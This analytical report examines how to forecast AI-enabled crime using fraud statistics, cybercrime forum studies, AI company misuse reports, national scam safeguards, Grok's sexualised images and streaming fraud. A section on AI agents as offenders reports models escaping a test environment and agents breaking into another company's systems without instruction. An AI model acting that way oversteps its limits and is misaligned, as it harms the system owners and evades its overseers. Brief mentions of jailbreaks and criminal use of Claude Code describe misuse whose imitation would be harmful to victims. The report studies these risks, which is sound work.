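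The eightfold rise in losses started from a tiny base. By comparison, UK Finance counted £215 million of remote card fraud in the first half of 2025. The rise may reflect both more use of AI by offenders and more awareness among victims, who by 2026 had heard many warnings about fake celebrity videos. A new reporting service may also record AI differently from the old one.

Warnings make fraud victims more likely to mention AI in their complaints, while more realistic AI voices and videos make them less likely to notice it. If AI-enabled fraud doubled and victims became half as likely to recognise it, the number of complaints tagged as AI-related would not change. A capability forecaster who expected better models to produce more of these complaints could therefore be wrong even if AI-enabled fraud rose as expected.

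### The crimes nobody reports

Most victims never file a complaint, so even the totals are uncertain. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which collects fraud reports from consumers, recorded $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, 27% more than in 2024. The FBI's figures grew by a similar 26%, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because some victims report to both agencies and publicity about scams would raise both counts. Investment scams caused the largest losses in both agencies' data. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that they made up $7.9 billion of the commission's total.

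Estimates of total losses are much larger and vary widely. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts them at $150 billion a year, while Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) cites estimates of more than $500 billion. If $150 billion is right for the United States, victims reported about 14% of their losses to the FBI in 2025. If actual losses had stayed at $150 billion, a rise in the reported share from 11% to 14% would account for all of the year's growth in reported losses, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion.

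Surveys can count victims who never reported the crime. Apetrei describes a survey by Experian, a credit-data company, in which almost one in five people had lost money to online fraud in the past year. The same share of American adults would be about 50 million people, compared with about a million complaints to the FBI. The survey figure is probably too high, since Experian sells fraud prevention and respondents may count a disputed delivery or an unwanted subscription as fraud. But even if the true figure were a quarter as high, fewer than one victim in ten would have complained to the FBI.

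Surveys that ask the same questions every year could show whether fraud is rising, even if people's willingness to report it changes. They would still be poor at detecting AI, because they rely on victims' impressions. In the Experian survey, 53% of businesses named AI-generated phishing as a concern, which measures worry rather than crime. To find out how many frauds involve AI, researchers need evidence from the offenders' side, such as their messages, tools and accounts with AI companies.

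## What criminal forums and AI companies' investigations show

Offenders trade advice, tools and boasts on internet forums, many of which anyone can join. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied more than 100 million posts from these forums, covering over 15 years, into an archive called CrimeBB. Hughes and colleagues searched it to learn how cybercriminals use AI.

They searched for threads (a first post together with its replies) that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model". After discarding threads from before November 2022, they had 97,895 threads, the latest from 10 December 2025. Many have little to do with AI, since words like "model" are also common in other conversations.

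Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across dates and forums, and another 300 across the subjects a statistical model had identified. The remaining 2,603 were all the threads a small AI model had labelled as relevant to AI-written code. About 80% of these were relevant, but the model almost always misjudged their content, so its count of 106 threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier is worthless. Including all the threads it had labelled also made AI coding look like the main use of AI in the underground, but other uses were far more common in the random samples.

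Hughes and colleagues later extended the search to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The extra seven months added about 77,000 threads, roughly four times as many per month as before. If the archive covered the same forums in the same way, offenders' interest in AI grew quickly in 2026.

### What offenders did with AI

AI helped most in trades that already depended on volume. Some forum members build websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn a little advertising money from each visit. They now use chatbots to fill hundreds of pages, for instance by turning a copied list of doctors' addresses into sentences so that Google doesn't penalise the site for lack of content. Others sell AI-written eBooks on fashionable subjects, often earning only a few hundred dollars a week. Members still do much of the work by hand, because they have to edit the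 text until it sounds human.

People who run fake social media accounts use AI to vary the accounts' behaviour, because platforms recognise bots by their patterns. Hughes and colleagues count this among the real gains from AI. In routine activity terms, the AI weakens a guardian, the platform's bot detection. Since January 2026, forum members have also talked more about phone farms, collections of real handsets that make a bot network look like many separate people.

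The results with code were more modest. Members who could already program said that chatbots saved them time on routine tasks, mostly for lawful work or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. Beginners gained little because they couldn't tell which part of a broken program to fix. "Vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it, became common on the forums from January 2026, but it did not make most members richer. Many announced a finished program and then complained that they could not make money from it.

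Chatbots built for criminals did worse. From 2023 sellers advertised products such as WormGPT, and journalists wrote about them at length, but most forum posts about them were speculation or requests for free access. The apparent developers of one such product admitted in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest moved to jailbreaks for mainstream models, but by late 2024 a jailbreak usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slow offenders down even when a determined person can get past them. They propose using prices to measure this effect. In 2023 one group charged a dollar for each fake nude image of a woman the customer chose, and that price should fall if a mainstream tool starts to make the images freely, as X's Grok did in early 2026.

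Romance scammers spend so much of their time in conversation that a capability forecaster would expect AI to help them greatly. Forum posts by romance scammers, and by people who pose as someone else to sell sexual chat, provide some evidence that it does. Members use AI to keep up more conversations at once, to make a few conversations more convincing and to get fake accounts past identity checks. One described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appearing on a video call with a false face. Another warned that victims can detect an automated chat when they ask a complicated question. A third guessed that if 5,000 members copied a scheme built on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail, because the company that had succeeded with it spent heavily on advertising and fake followers.

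Hughes and colleagues found almost no new kinds of crime. Nobody was selling AI agents to run servers, manage hijacked computers or cash out stolen money. Members who discussed deepfakes in company fraud mostly repeated news reports. The nearest thing to a new market was an attempt to make chatbots recommend a member's own products. One member claimed to own over 30% of the sources that a chatbot used for questions on a niche subject, but said this had not yet brought in visitors.

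These negative findings depend on how one interprets a lack of discussion on the forums. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI agents were profitable, guides and services would have appeared for sale, as they did with earlier tools. Yet when discussion of automated article writing declined over the period, they suggested that the methods had matured and members had less need to talk about them. Their distinction is defensible, because members had first gone through a period of openly discussed experiments with article writing, but not with agents. But if a small group kept a profitable method to itself, the forums would show as little discussion as if the method had never worked.

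### Why skill was seldom the limit

Until the early 1990s most cybercriminals were skilled enthusiasts who built their own tools. Toolmakers then began selling to less skilled customers, who needed help using the tools, and the makers found it more profitable to run them as a service. An offender today can rent hijacked computers and buy ready-made scripts and fake websites. *Crime is boring*, a paper on this work, describes it as industrialised, with low-paid contractors doing the tedious maintenance. Many offenders were therefore already paying others for the technical skill that AI now provides by writing code.

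Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that almost every cybercrime is reported as a sophisticated attack, and they blame incentives for the exaggeration. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the intruders seem highly skilled, and a security firm can sell more protection. A forecaster who believes such reports will overestimate how much crime a lack of skill prevents, and therefore how much crime AI will enable.

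*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treated each type of cybercrime as a start-up company to find the limits that matter more. Its six-stage model, which Hughes and colleagues also use, runs from preconditions to saturation.

A gang cannot raise outside capital as a legal start-up can, so it has to pay for new tools out of its profits. A technique that works in a laboratory may therefore take years to become a business. A post about the paper on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares a cybercrime gang to "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The table applies the six stages to the bank phishing fraud and adds what the forum evidence suggests about AI.

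| Stage | In the phishing fraud | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Customers bank online and expect messages from the bank | Little yet; companies' AI agents may create new ones |
| Barriers to entry | Fake websites, sending software | Small, because offenders could already buy both |
| Ways to scale up | Bulk messages | Cheaper and more varied text |
| Bottlenecks | Phone calls for one-time codes, money mules | Some help with conversation, almost none with cashing out |
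| Absent or ineffective defenders | Filters and payment checks that miss the fraud | Varied text hides the patterns that filters look for |
| Saturation | Few suitable accounts left, wary customers | Arrives sooner as volume rises |

Capability tests are most informative about barriers to entry and ways to scale up. Preconditions, defenders and saturation are mostly matters of opportunity. Anderson and colleagues say their framework may help predict which new cybercrimes will succeed, but the forecaster still has to judge which stage is holding a crime back.

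Evidence from a different forum suggests that cashing out is one such stage. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and assigned each community to a step of a fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money. They then searched the text for 32 AI-related expressions.

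| Step | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Monthly mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, but it appears in only 1% of the content. The low figures for laundering, at the end of the chain, are more informative. The laundering community mentioned AI five times, compared with about 33 expected at the forum's average rate of 0.30%, and did not mention it at all until February 2025. Laundering posts also drew the most replies, with a median of four against two or three elsewhere. Members evidently needed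 help with cashing out but rarely mentioned AI when they discussed it.

A keyword search misses people who use AI without mentioning it, and launderers have good reason not to mention it. Still, the result agrees with the CrimeBB study, which found nobody selling AI agents for cashing out, so a shortage of money mules probably still limits phishing gangs.

### Income lost to other people's AI

Forum members also complained that AI was costing them money. From 2024, members who lived off website advertising reported falling income. They blamed Google's AI summaries, which answer questions above the list of links, and people asking chatbots instead of visiting websites. Some romance scammers said that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and that people who had seen a lot of automated content had become harder to fool. These scammers also blamed the rise of OnlyFans, a site where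 customers pay for sexual content and agencies manage many of the performers, though its rise had little connection to AI.

In these accounts, the public's routines changed in ways that left offenders with fewer suitable targets, while offenders' tools improved. A forecaster who looked only at AI's ability to write web pages or love letters would have predicted growth in both trades. The complaints are weaker evidence than measurements, because people whose income has fallen may prefer to blame Google rather than their own websites. Competition from other spammers could also have reduced their income.

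Competition can explain why offenders adopt AI widely without becoming better off. Suppose 100 spammers each run 10 websites and share a million visits a month, or 10,000 visits each. If AI lets every one of them run 100 websites and the number of searchers stays the same, each spammer still gets 10,000 visits. A spammer who stays with 10 websites gets only about 1,000, so everyone has to adopt AI to keep up. If AI summaries then keep 40% of searchers from visiting the websites, each spammer's total falls to 6,000. In this example, all the spammers have adopted AI and the volume of spam has risen tenfold, but they earn less than before.

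Hughes and colleagues expect businesses to reverse this effect by creating new targets. They think new criminal markets will emerge once companies hand whole tasks over to AI agents, which most have not yet managed to do. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* attributes the immediate danger to companies and members of the public who adopt poorly secured AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that wide consumer use of AI, such as small models that run on a phone, could create new openings for attack.

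This opportunity-based forecast is specific enough to test. If it is right, crimes against companies' AI agents should rise and fall with the number of agents that can move money or read confidential data. They should stay rare where few companies use such agents, even if offenders have the best models.

AI may also increase the number of offenders. From mid-2025, forum members worried increasingly about losing programming work to AI, and by 2026 many reported falling prices for software. Some of those who discussed their finances were doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled programmers into crime, and that this may be AI's most important effect on cybercrime. Neither kind of forecast tracks how many people turn to crime, so neither is well suited to predicting this effect.

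### What companies and the police see

AI companies see offenders through the accounts they use. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that criminals were using AI agents to carry out attacks as well as to get advice, and that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. According to the news site CyberScoop, the report's main claim is that state-sponsored hackers have lost the skill advantage they used to have over lone criminals. The report's cases include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

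In January 2025 Google reported that hackers using its Gemini model worked faster but had not developed new abilities, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT that October. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the larger change in Anthropic's later cases may reflect a real difference in what hackers can do with AI, as well as a difference in the companies' judgement.

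Anthropic's broadest evidence is a study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to make attack tools such as malware. This is consistent with the forum study, because the accounts show what people asked for, while the forums suggest how little many of them got out of it. Anthropic had also selected the accounts for cyber misuse. Anthropic writes in the study that "orchestration", meaning the coordination of many tools and steps into one attack, now separates high-risk from low-risk offenders, and technical skill no longer does. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that organisation was the difficult part of scaling up.

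The two bodies of evidence differ mainly on break-ins. Bulk fraud never needed much technical skill, so AI that supplies skill changes it little. Finding an unknown flaw in a company's software takes a lot of skill, so the capability forecast is more likely to be right there. Few people on the forums ever did such work, which may be why Hughes and colleagues saw no change in it.

Police and government specialists report faster growth than the forum researchers do. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton et al., 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, concluded that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but that there was widespread evidence of a "substantial acceleration", including in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. Burton and co-authors spent four months interviewing and consulting people in government,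 industry and the police in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

AI-enabled crime can be at an early stage and still be accelerating rapidly. British reports that mention AI, for example, rose fivefold in a year from a base of 193. But the Turing Institute team relied on what its interviewees had noticed. Its main recommendation was that a taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work on organised crime, should collect data on how criminal groups use AI. That suggests nobody yet had the figures needed to measure the acceleration. The National Crime Agency (2026) has since linked growth in investment fraud to online advertisements, and growth in remote card fraud to stolen data for sale online. Remote card fraud rose by 22%, from 1.36 million cases in the first half of 2024 to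 1.66 million in the first half of 2025.

Of the four crimes Burton names, child sexual abuse material is the most likely to follow AI capability closely. In *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, Lawal and Jones describe a study that collected 3,512 such AI-generated images from one dark-web forum, 90% of them realistic enough for the law to treat as real. An offender commits the offence by making an image with AI. The crime doesn't require a bank to approve a payment or a mule to withdraw cash, so there are few later steps at which a guardian could intervene.

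### Two cases in detail

The best-known case in Anthropic's August 2025 report is an extortion campaign that hit at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) says that a single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for almost every part of the attacks. The tool searched for targets, harvested login details, entered networks, chose which files to copy, and read the victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand.

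Criminals were already doing all of these things. The baseline in SaferAI's ransomware model is a group of ten people, so AI's main contribution here was probably labour. In the formula for the number of crimes, it raised attempts per offender. The victims' weaknesses were old ones that let the attacker enter their networks with stolen login details and copy confidential files before anyone intervened. A second login check or an alarm on large transfers might have stopped the AI as easily as a human intruder, but an attacker who can try thousands of organisations needs only a few that lack these protections.

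In the second case, which Lawal and Jones describe, an employee of a company in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. Fraudsters who impersonate executives had mostly relied on email, and a suspicious employee could check by asking for a call. AI allowed the fraudsters to get past that check.

But the fraud also required a company where one employee could be tricked into sending $25 million. If the company's rules had required staff to call the executives back on a known number, better deepfakes would not have helped. A capability forecaster could have predicted that criminals would be able to fake a video call, but would also have needed to know how companies authorise payments to predict how much they would steal. The $25 million equals only 0.9% of the losses from business email compromise that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024.

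Both cases became famous because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often AI makes the difference. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had used its coding tool to run common open-source hacking programs on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate. Published cases normally describe successful attacks in far more detail than failed attempts.

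### What each source is likely to miss

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums give a limited view, because they leave out invitation-only groups and cybercriminals may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Offenders also have more reason to post about failing with AI than about making good money with it. Some of the hostility to AI on the forums is cultural, since members proud of their technical skill look down on people who let a machine write their code. All of this would make AI look less useful than it is.

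Companies have the opposite problem. They see only the accounts they catch on their own services, and they decide which cases to publish. Publishing a dramatic case draws attention to the model's power and the investigators' skill, but a company might also leave out a case that embarrasses it, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Outsiders generally can't check, because the companies don't release the underlying data.

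The sources also influence each other. Forum members discuss news stories about AI crime, many of which come from company reports, and the Turing Institute consulted people in industry. When all three mention deepfake fraud, those mentions may not be independent.

The forums and the company reports could both be accurate. Suppose that 10,000 equally active offenders try AI, 9,900 gain nothing, and 100 commit 20 times as many crimes as before. Somebody who reads posts by a random 3,000 of them will find about 30 success stories, or fewer if successful offenders keep quiet, and will reasonably conclude that AI makes little difference to most offenders. A company that publishes its ten most serious investigations may describe ten offenders who all benefited from AI. Total crime has risen by 19%, but that figure can't be calculated from either source.

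### AI agents as offenders

So far the offender has always been a person. Hughes and colleagues call scenarios in which semi-autonomous AI agents become major actors in cybercrime "entirely hypothetical", although they cite a case of models escaping from a test environment. In July 2026 AI agents under test broke into another company's systems without instructions from any human criminal. Forecasters can no longer treat the possibility as hypothetical, although one incident does not make agents major actors.

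Such a break-in is a crime by AI, if it is a crime at all, so a forecast of AI-enabled crime would leave it out. Routine activity theory seems at first to cover this kind of offender well. Felson deliberately left motive aside, so a "likely offender" could be a program, and the agents still needed an inadequately guarded target that they could reach.

The theory takes the supply of offenders as given, which is often a fair approximation for people over a year or two because a population changes slowly. But a company can start thousands of AI agents in an afternoon, so a forecaster would need to know how many are running, how often they break rules when it helps them finish a task, and which systems they can reach. Laboratory tests can directly address how often agents break rules, which gives capability-based forecasting an advantage it lacks with human offenders.

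Agents may also avoid the limits that held back the human offenders on the forums. An agent that breaks into a system to complete its task doesn't need money mules or lose income to competing criminals. The most useful guardians are then the developer, who can limit the agent's access or shut it down, and the operators of the systems it can reach. The developer is also the agent's handler, and past crime rates are little help in judging how well AI companies perform that role.

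## Countries and services with the same AI but different safeguards

The leading AI models became available in many countries at about the same time, and a fraudster can use them against victims anywhere. If scam losses fall in one country and double in another, most of the difference must come from something other than the models, such as banks' checks or police work. The same reasoning applies to online services targeted by offenders with the same tools.

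A simple model shows what such a comparison can measure. Suppose that better AI multiplies losses by A in every country, and that everything local to country i, including its safeguards, multiplies them by Sᵢ. Then

growth in losses in country i = A × Sᵢ

Dividing one country's growth factor by another's cancels A. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.03. The *Targeting scams report* from Scamwatch, Australia's official scam-reporting service, gives losses of A$3.1 billion in 2022 and A$2.18 billion in 2025, a factor of 0.70. The American factor is therefore 2.9 times the Australian one, and if the model holds, local differences explain all of that gap.

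Because A cancels out, the comparison cannot measure it. If AI had no effect on losses, local factors cut Australian losses by 30%. If AI doubled losses everywhere, local factors cut them by 65% in Australia and made almost no difference in the United States. The comparison can refute the view that losses follow AI capability regardless of local safeguards, but not the view that AI made losses higher everywhere than they would otherwise have been.

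A may also vary between countries. AI translation probably helped offenders less in the United States, Australia, Britain and Singapore, where many people speak English, than in a country such as Japan.

### Scam losses in four countries

The table shows reported losses in each country's own currency, in billions, and the main safeguard that each government introduced.

| Country | Main safeguard | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
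|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.18 | −19% |
| Britain | Compulsory reimbursement, October 2024 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.28 | +9% |
| Singapore | Shared liability for phishing, December 2024 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.91 | +40% |
| United States | No national equivalent | 12.5 | 16.6 | 20.9 | +67% |

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened on 1 July 2023, passes information about scams to companies that can block them. MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting* says that in 2025 the centre referred more than 8,400 websites for assessment, which led to the removal of more than 7,500 scam addresses. The timing only partly supports the view that the centre reduced losses. Losses fell by A$0.4 billion in 2023, when the centre was open for half the year, and by another A$0.7 billion in 2024, but they rose by 7.8% in 2025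 while it was still operating.

Parliament also passed a Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. According to the Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction*, consumer groups complained a year later that it was still "gathering dust", so it cannot have affected the 2025 figures. Scammers seem to have changed how they reach people. Reports of contact by text message fell by 62% in 2025, from 77,365 to 29,058, while losses to scams that began online rose by 21%. This could be tactical displacement, but the figures do not show whether the same offenders caused both changes.

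Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The rule gives banks a financial reason to question suspicious payments, though it does not make anyone harder to deceive. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, in the rule's first 18 months, compared with 61% in 2024. Still, Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

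An opportunity forecaster who expected the rule to cut these losses would have been wrong, though the rule covers fewer payments than its name suggests. If £316 million was 88% of the losses it covered, those losses came to about £359 million over 18 months, or £239 million a year, which is about two fifths of the £576.4 million lost in 2025. This estimate is rough because the regulator counts closed claims over a different period.

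The consumer organisation Which? (2026) blames increasingly sophisticated AI for a sharp rise in losses from international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers. But a convincing AI-written message should help a fraudster just as much with a covered transfer, so AI alone does not explain why the growth was concentrated outside the rule. Banks may have checked uncovered payments less carefully, or fraudsters may have steered victims towards them.

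UK losses to unauthorised fraud, which is mostly card fraud, fell by 5% to £703.4 million in 2025, while the number of fraud cases of all kinds rose by 11% to a record 4.06 million. Offenders apparently succeeded more often but took less each time, which is what we would expect if attempts became cheaper and banks' checks stopped the larger payments. AI or ordinary automation could have made attempts cheaper. UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one victim can appear several times.

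Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework requires banks first, and telephone companies second, to repay victims of some phishing scams if the firms neglected specified duties. Scam cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, the rule's first full year. Much of the fall must have another cause, because phishing accounted for only 19% of scam cases in the first half of 2025 (3,779 of 19,665). The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) attributes the continued decline to several measures, including directives ordering Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams.

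Losses in Singapore were still 40% higher in 2025 than in 2023. The number of scams and cybercrimes there had also risen by half in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, from 33,669 to 50,376. Australian losses fell that year. If better AI pushed up crime in both countries, something in Australia must have outweighed its effect there.

### Reporting, population and record years

Exchange rates do not distort these trends, because each series is in its own currency. Population growth is far too small to explain a doubling of American losses in three years. Australia's population and prices rose while its losses fell, so the real fall per person was larger than 30%.

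Changes in reporting are harder to rule out. British figures come from banks and card companies, and Australian figures combine five sources, including one that banks supply. American figures come entirely from complaints to the FBI, so they could rise even if fraud did not.

According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put true losses at $148.2 billion in 2025, up 25.8% on 2024. But the federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, and its figures for all losses, cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are each about 7.1 times the FBI's. An estimate that multiplies reported losses by a constant grows at the same rate as they do, so it cannot show whether reporting changed.

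Part of Britain's 9% rise in the table comes from a revision to the 2024 total. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) gave the original total, but UK Finance says the £1.28 billion for 2025 was only 4% higher than the year before, so the revised 2024 total must be about £1.23 billion. The reimbursement rule could also have raised reported losses by giving victims a reason to come forward, although this would not explain the growth in transfers that the rule excludes.

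Singapore revises its figures too. The police first put scam losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to Must Share News' *Scam cases in S’pore drop by 26% in first half of 2025* (2025), and later at S$500.2 million. The first published figure for the first half of 2026, S$410.6 million, is 18% below the revised 2025 figure but only 10% below the original. If the police revise the new figure upward by a similar proportion, the decline will shrink to about 10%.

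Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean. Australia's losses peaked in 2022, the year before the centre opened. The Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) reports that four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the S$1.1 billion lost in 2024. Without them, 2024 losses would have been about S$875 million, less than the S$913 million lost in 2025. The fall in the number of cases is better evidence of improvement, because four cases hardly affect a total of 51,501.

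Countries with more fraud may also adopt stricter safeguards, which makes comparing fraud levels misleading. At recent exchange rates, reported losses in 2025 were roughly $120 per person in Singapore, $60 in the United States, $55 in Australia and $25 in Britain. Comparing only these levels could make it look as if Singapore's safeguards cause fraud.

### Scams that move abroad

Gangs that find Australians or Singaporeans harder to rob might turn to Americans. That would make the safeguards look more effective than they are, just as thieves who switched to older cars made immobilisers look more effective. But displacement could explain only a small part of the rise in American losses, because Singapore and Australia are much smaller countries. Losses in Singapore fell by about S$199 million (roughly US$157 million) in 2025, which is less than 4% of the rise in American losses that year.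 Australia's losses fell by about US$740 million between 2022 and 2024, or 12% of the American rise over the same two years.

Displacement could therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the United States and the other countries. It could still have cancelled much of the safeguards' worldwide benefit, because a small rise in American losses can offset Singapore's entire gain. To find out, investigators would need to trace the same gangs across borders, for example through bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets.

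Government impersonation scams grew quickly in both Singapore and the United States, although the two countries had opposite overall scam trends. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports that these cases rose by 123.6% in Singapore in 2025, while the total number of scam cases fell. American losses to government impersonation almost doubled in the same year. This is the clearest sign in the national figures of a cause that several countries share, which could be either AI or an effective cover story. Singapore's safeguards evidently did less against this scam than against others.

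### Grok's image generator

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after X introduced a one-click editing feature.

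The centre, a campaigning non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. An AI-assisted check classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. That implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children among the 4.6 million, with a range of 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported a separate estimate of at least 1.8 million images of women. Both estimates count sexualised images, some of which were probably legal, for instance because the people in them had agreed.

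X restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder, and tightened the limits the following week after authorities in several countries intervened. No published estimate appears to cover the weeks after that, so the effect of the limits is unknown. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after X imposed the limits, so some users may have moved from the site to the app. The centre's sample includes the first day or two of restrictions, so a daily breakdown could show whether they had any immediate effect.

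People could already make such images in 2023, when one group in the CrimeBB archive was selling fake nudes for a dollar each. At that price, 3 million images would have cost $3 million, but X users could make them without paying or finding a seller. The Decoder traces the flood to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, which advertised the feature to a huge audience.

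Easy access and the lack of a safeguard came at the same time, so we cannot tell from this episode how much each contributed. Both were probably necessary, since a one-click tool that refused to undress real people would have produced few of these images, and an unrestricted tool that was hard to find would have attracted fewer users. The AI's capabilities probably changed very little during those two weeks, so they do not explain the timing.

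Testing Grok's finished image feature before launch would have revealed the danger, because the test would have covered the safeguards as well as the model. A forecaster who measured only the quality of the images would have missed it. To estimate the number of images, the forecaster would also have needed to know how many people used X, how many photographs they had posted, and how prominently the site would display the feature.

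### AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery

Making child sexual abuse imagery with AI is itself the offence, so the AI's ability matters more directly than it does in fraud. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

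Earlier figures show a large shift from still images to video as AI video was becoming realistic. Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). These figures imply that the 2024 total was about 7,000, almost all still images, and that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. An opportunity forecaster would have struggled to predict this shift, because nothing obvious had changed in targets or guardians.

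The 2026 figures cover only still images, so they do not show whether the number of videos kept growing. They also measure what the foundation's analysts find, which depends on where they look and for how long. One offender can make thousands of images, so a rise in images need not mean more offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 images the foundation acted on in 2025. The crime therefore still mostly involves photographs and videos of real abuse, so its total would be a poor test of a forecast about AI.

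Reports from children provide a partial check that does not depend on the analysts' searches. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) says that a removal service for under-18s received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involving images that the children believed were fake, against 397 in all of 2025. This was about twice the 2025 rate, but some of the images were made with ordinary editing software, and the service may have become better known.

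Safeguards still matter for this crime, but most of them concern the AI model. Britain has banned adapting AI models to make such material and distributing models adapted for it, and the foundation wants governments to require that "uncensored" tools be safe by design. A forecaster should therefore track which models can produce realistic images and video, and which of those models offenders can run without a developer's restrictions.

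### Streaming fraud on Deezer

Music streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a track. In streaming fraud, offenders upload tracks, have automated accounts play them and collect the royalties. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that services pay royalties from a limited pool of revenue, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for musicians. AI makes the tracks almost free to produce, and an offender can spread the plays over thousands of them so that none looks suspicious.

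*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports that the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In early 2025 it received about 10,000 a day (StereoNET, *Deezer says AI music now makes up 44% of new uploads*, 2026). Yet these tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams in October, the same range Deezer gave in January, when it was receiving 60,000 a day.

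Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (2026) reports that Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams. If 85% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, those fraudulent streams made up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, or about 11% to 32% of the fraud. At least two thirds of the fraudulent streams therefore went to tracks that Deezer did not classify as fully AI-generated.

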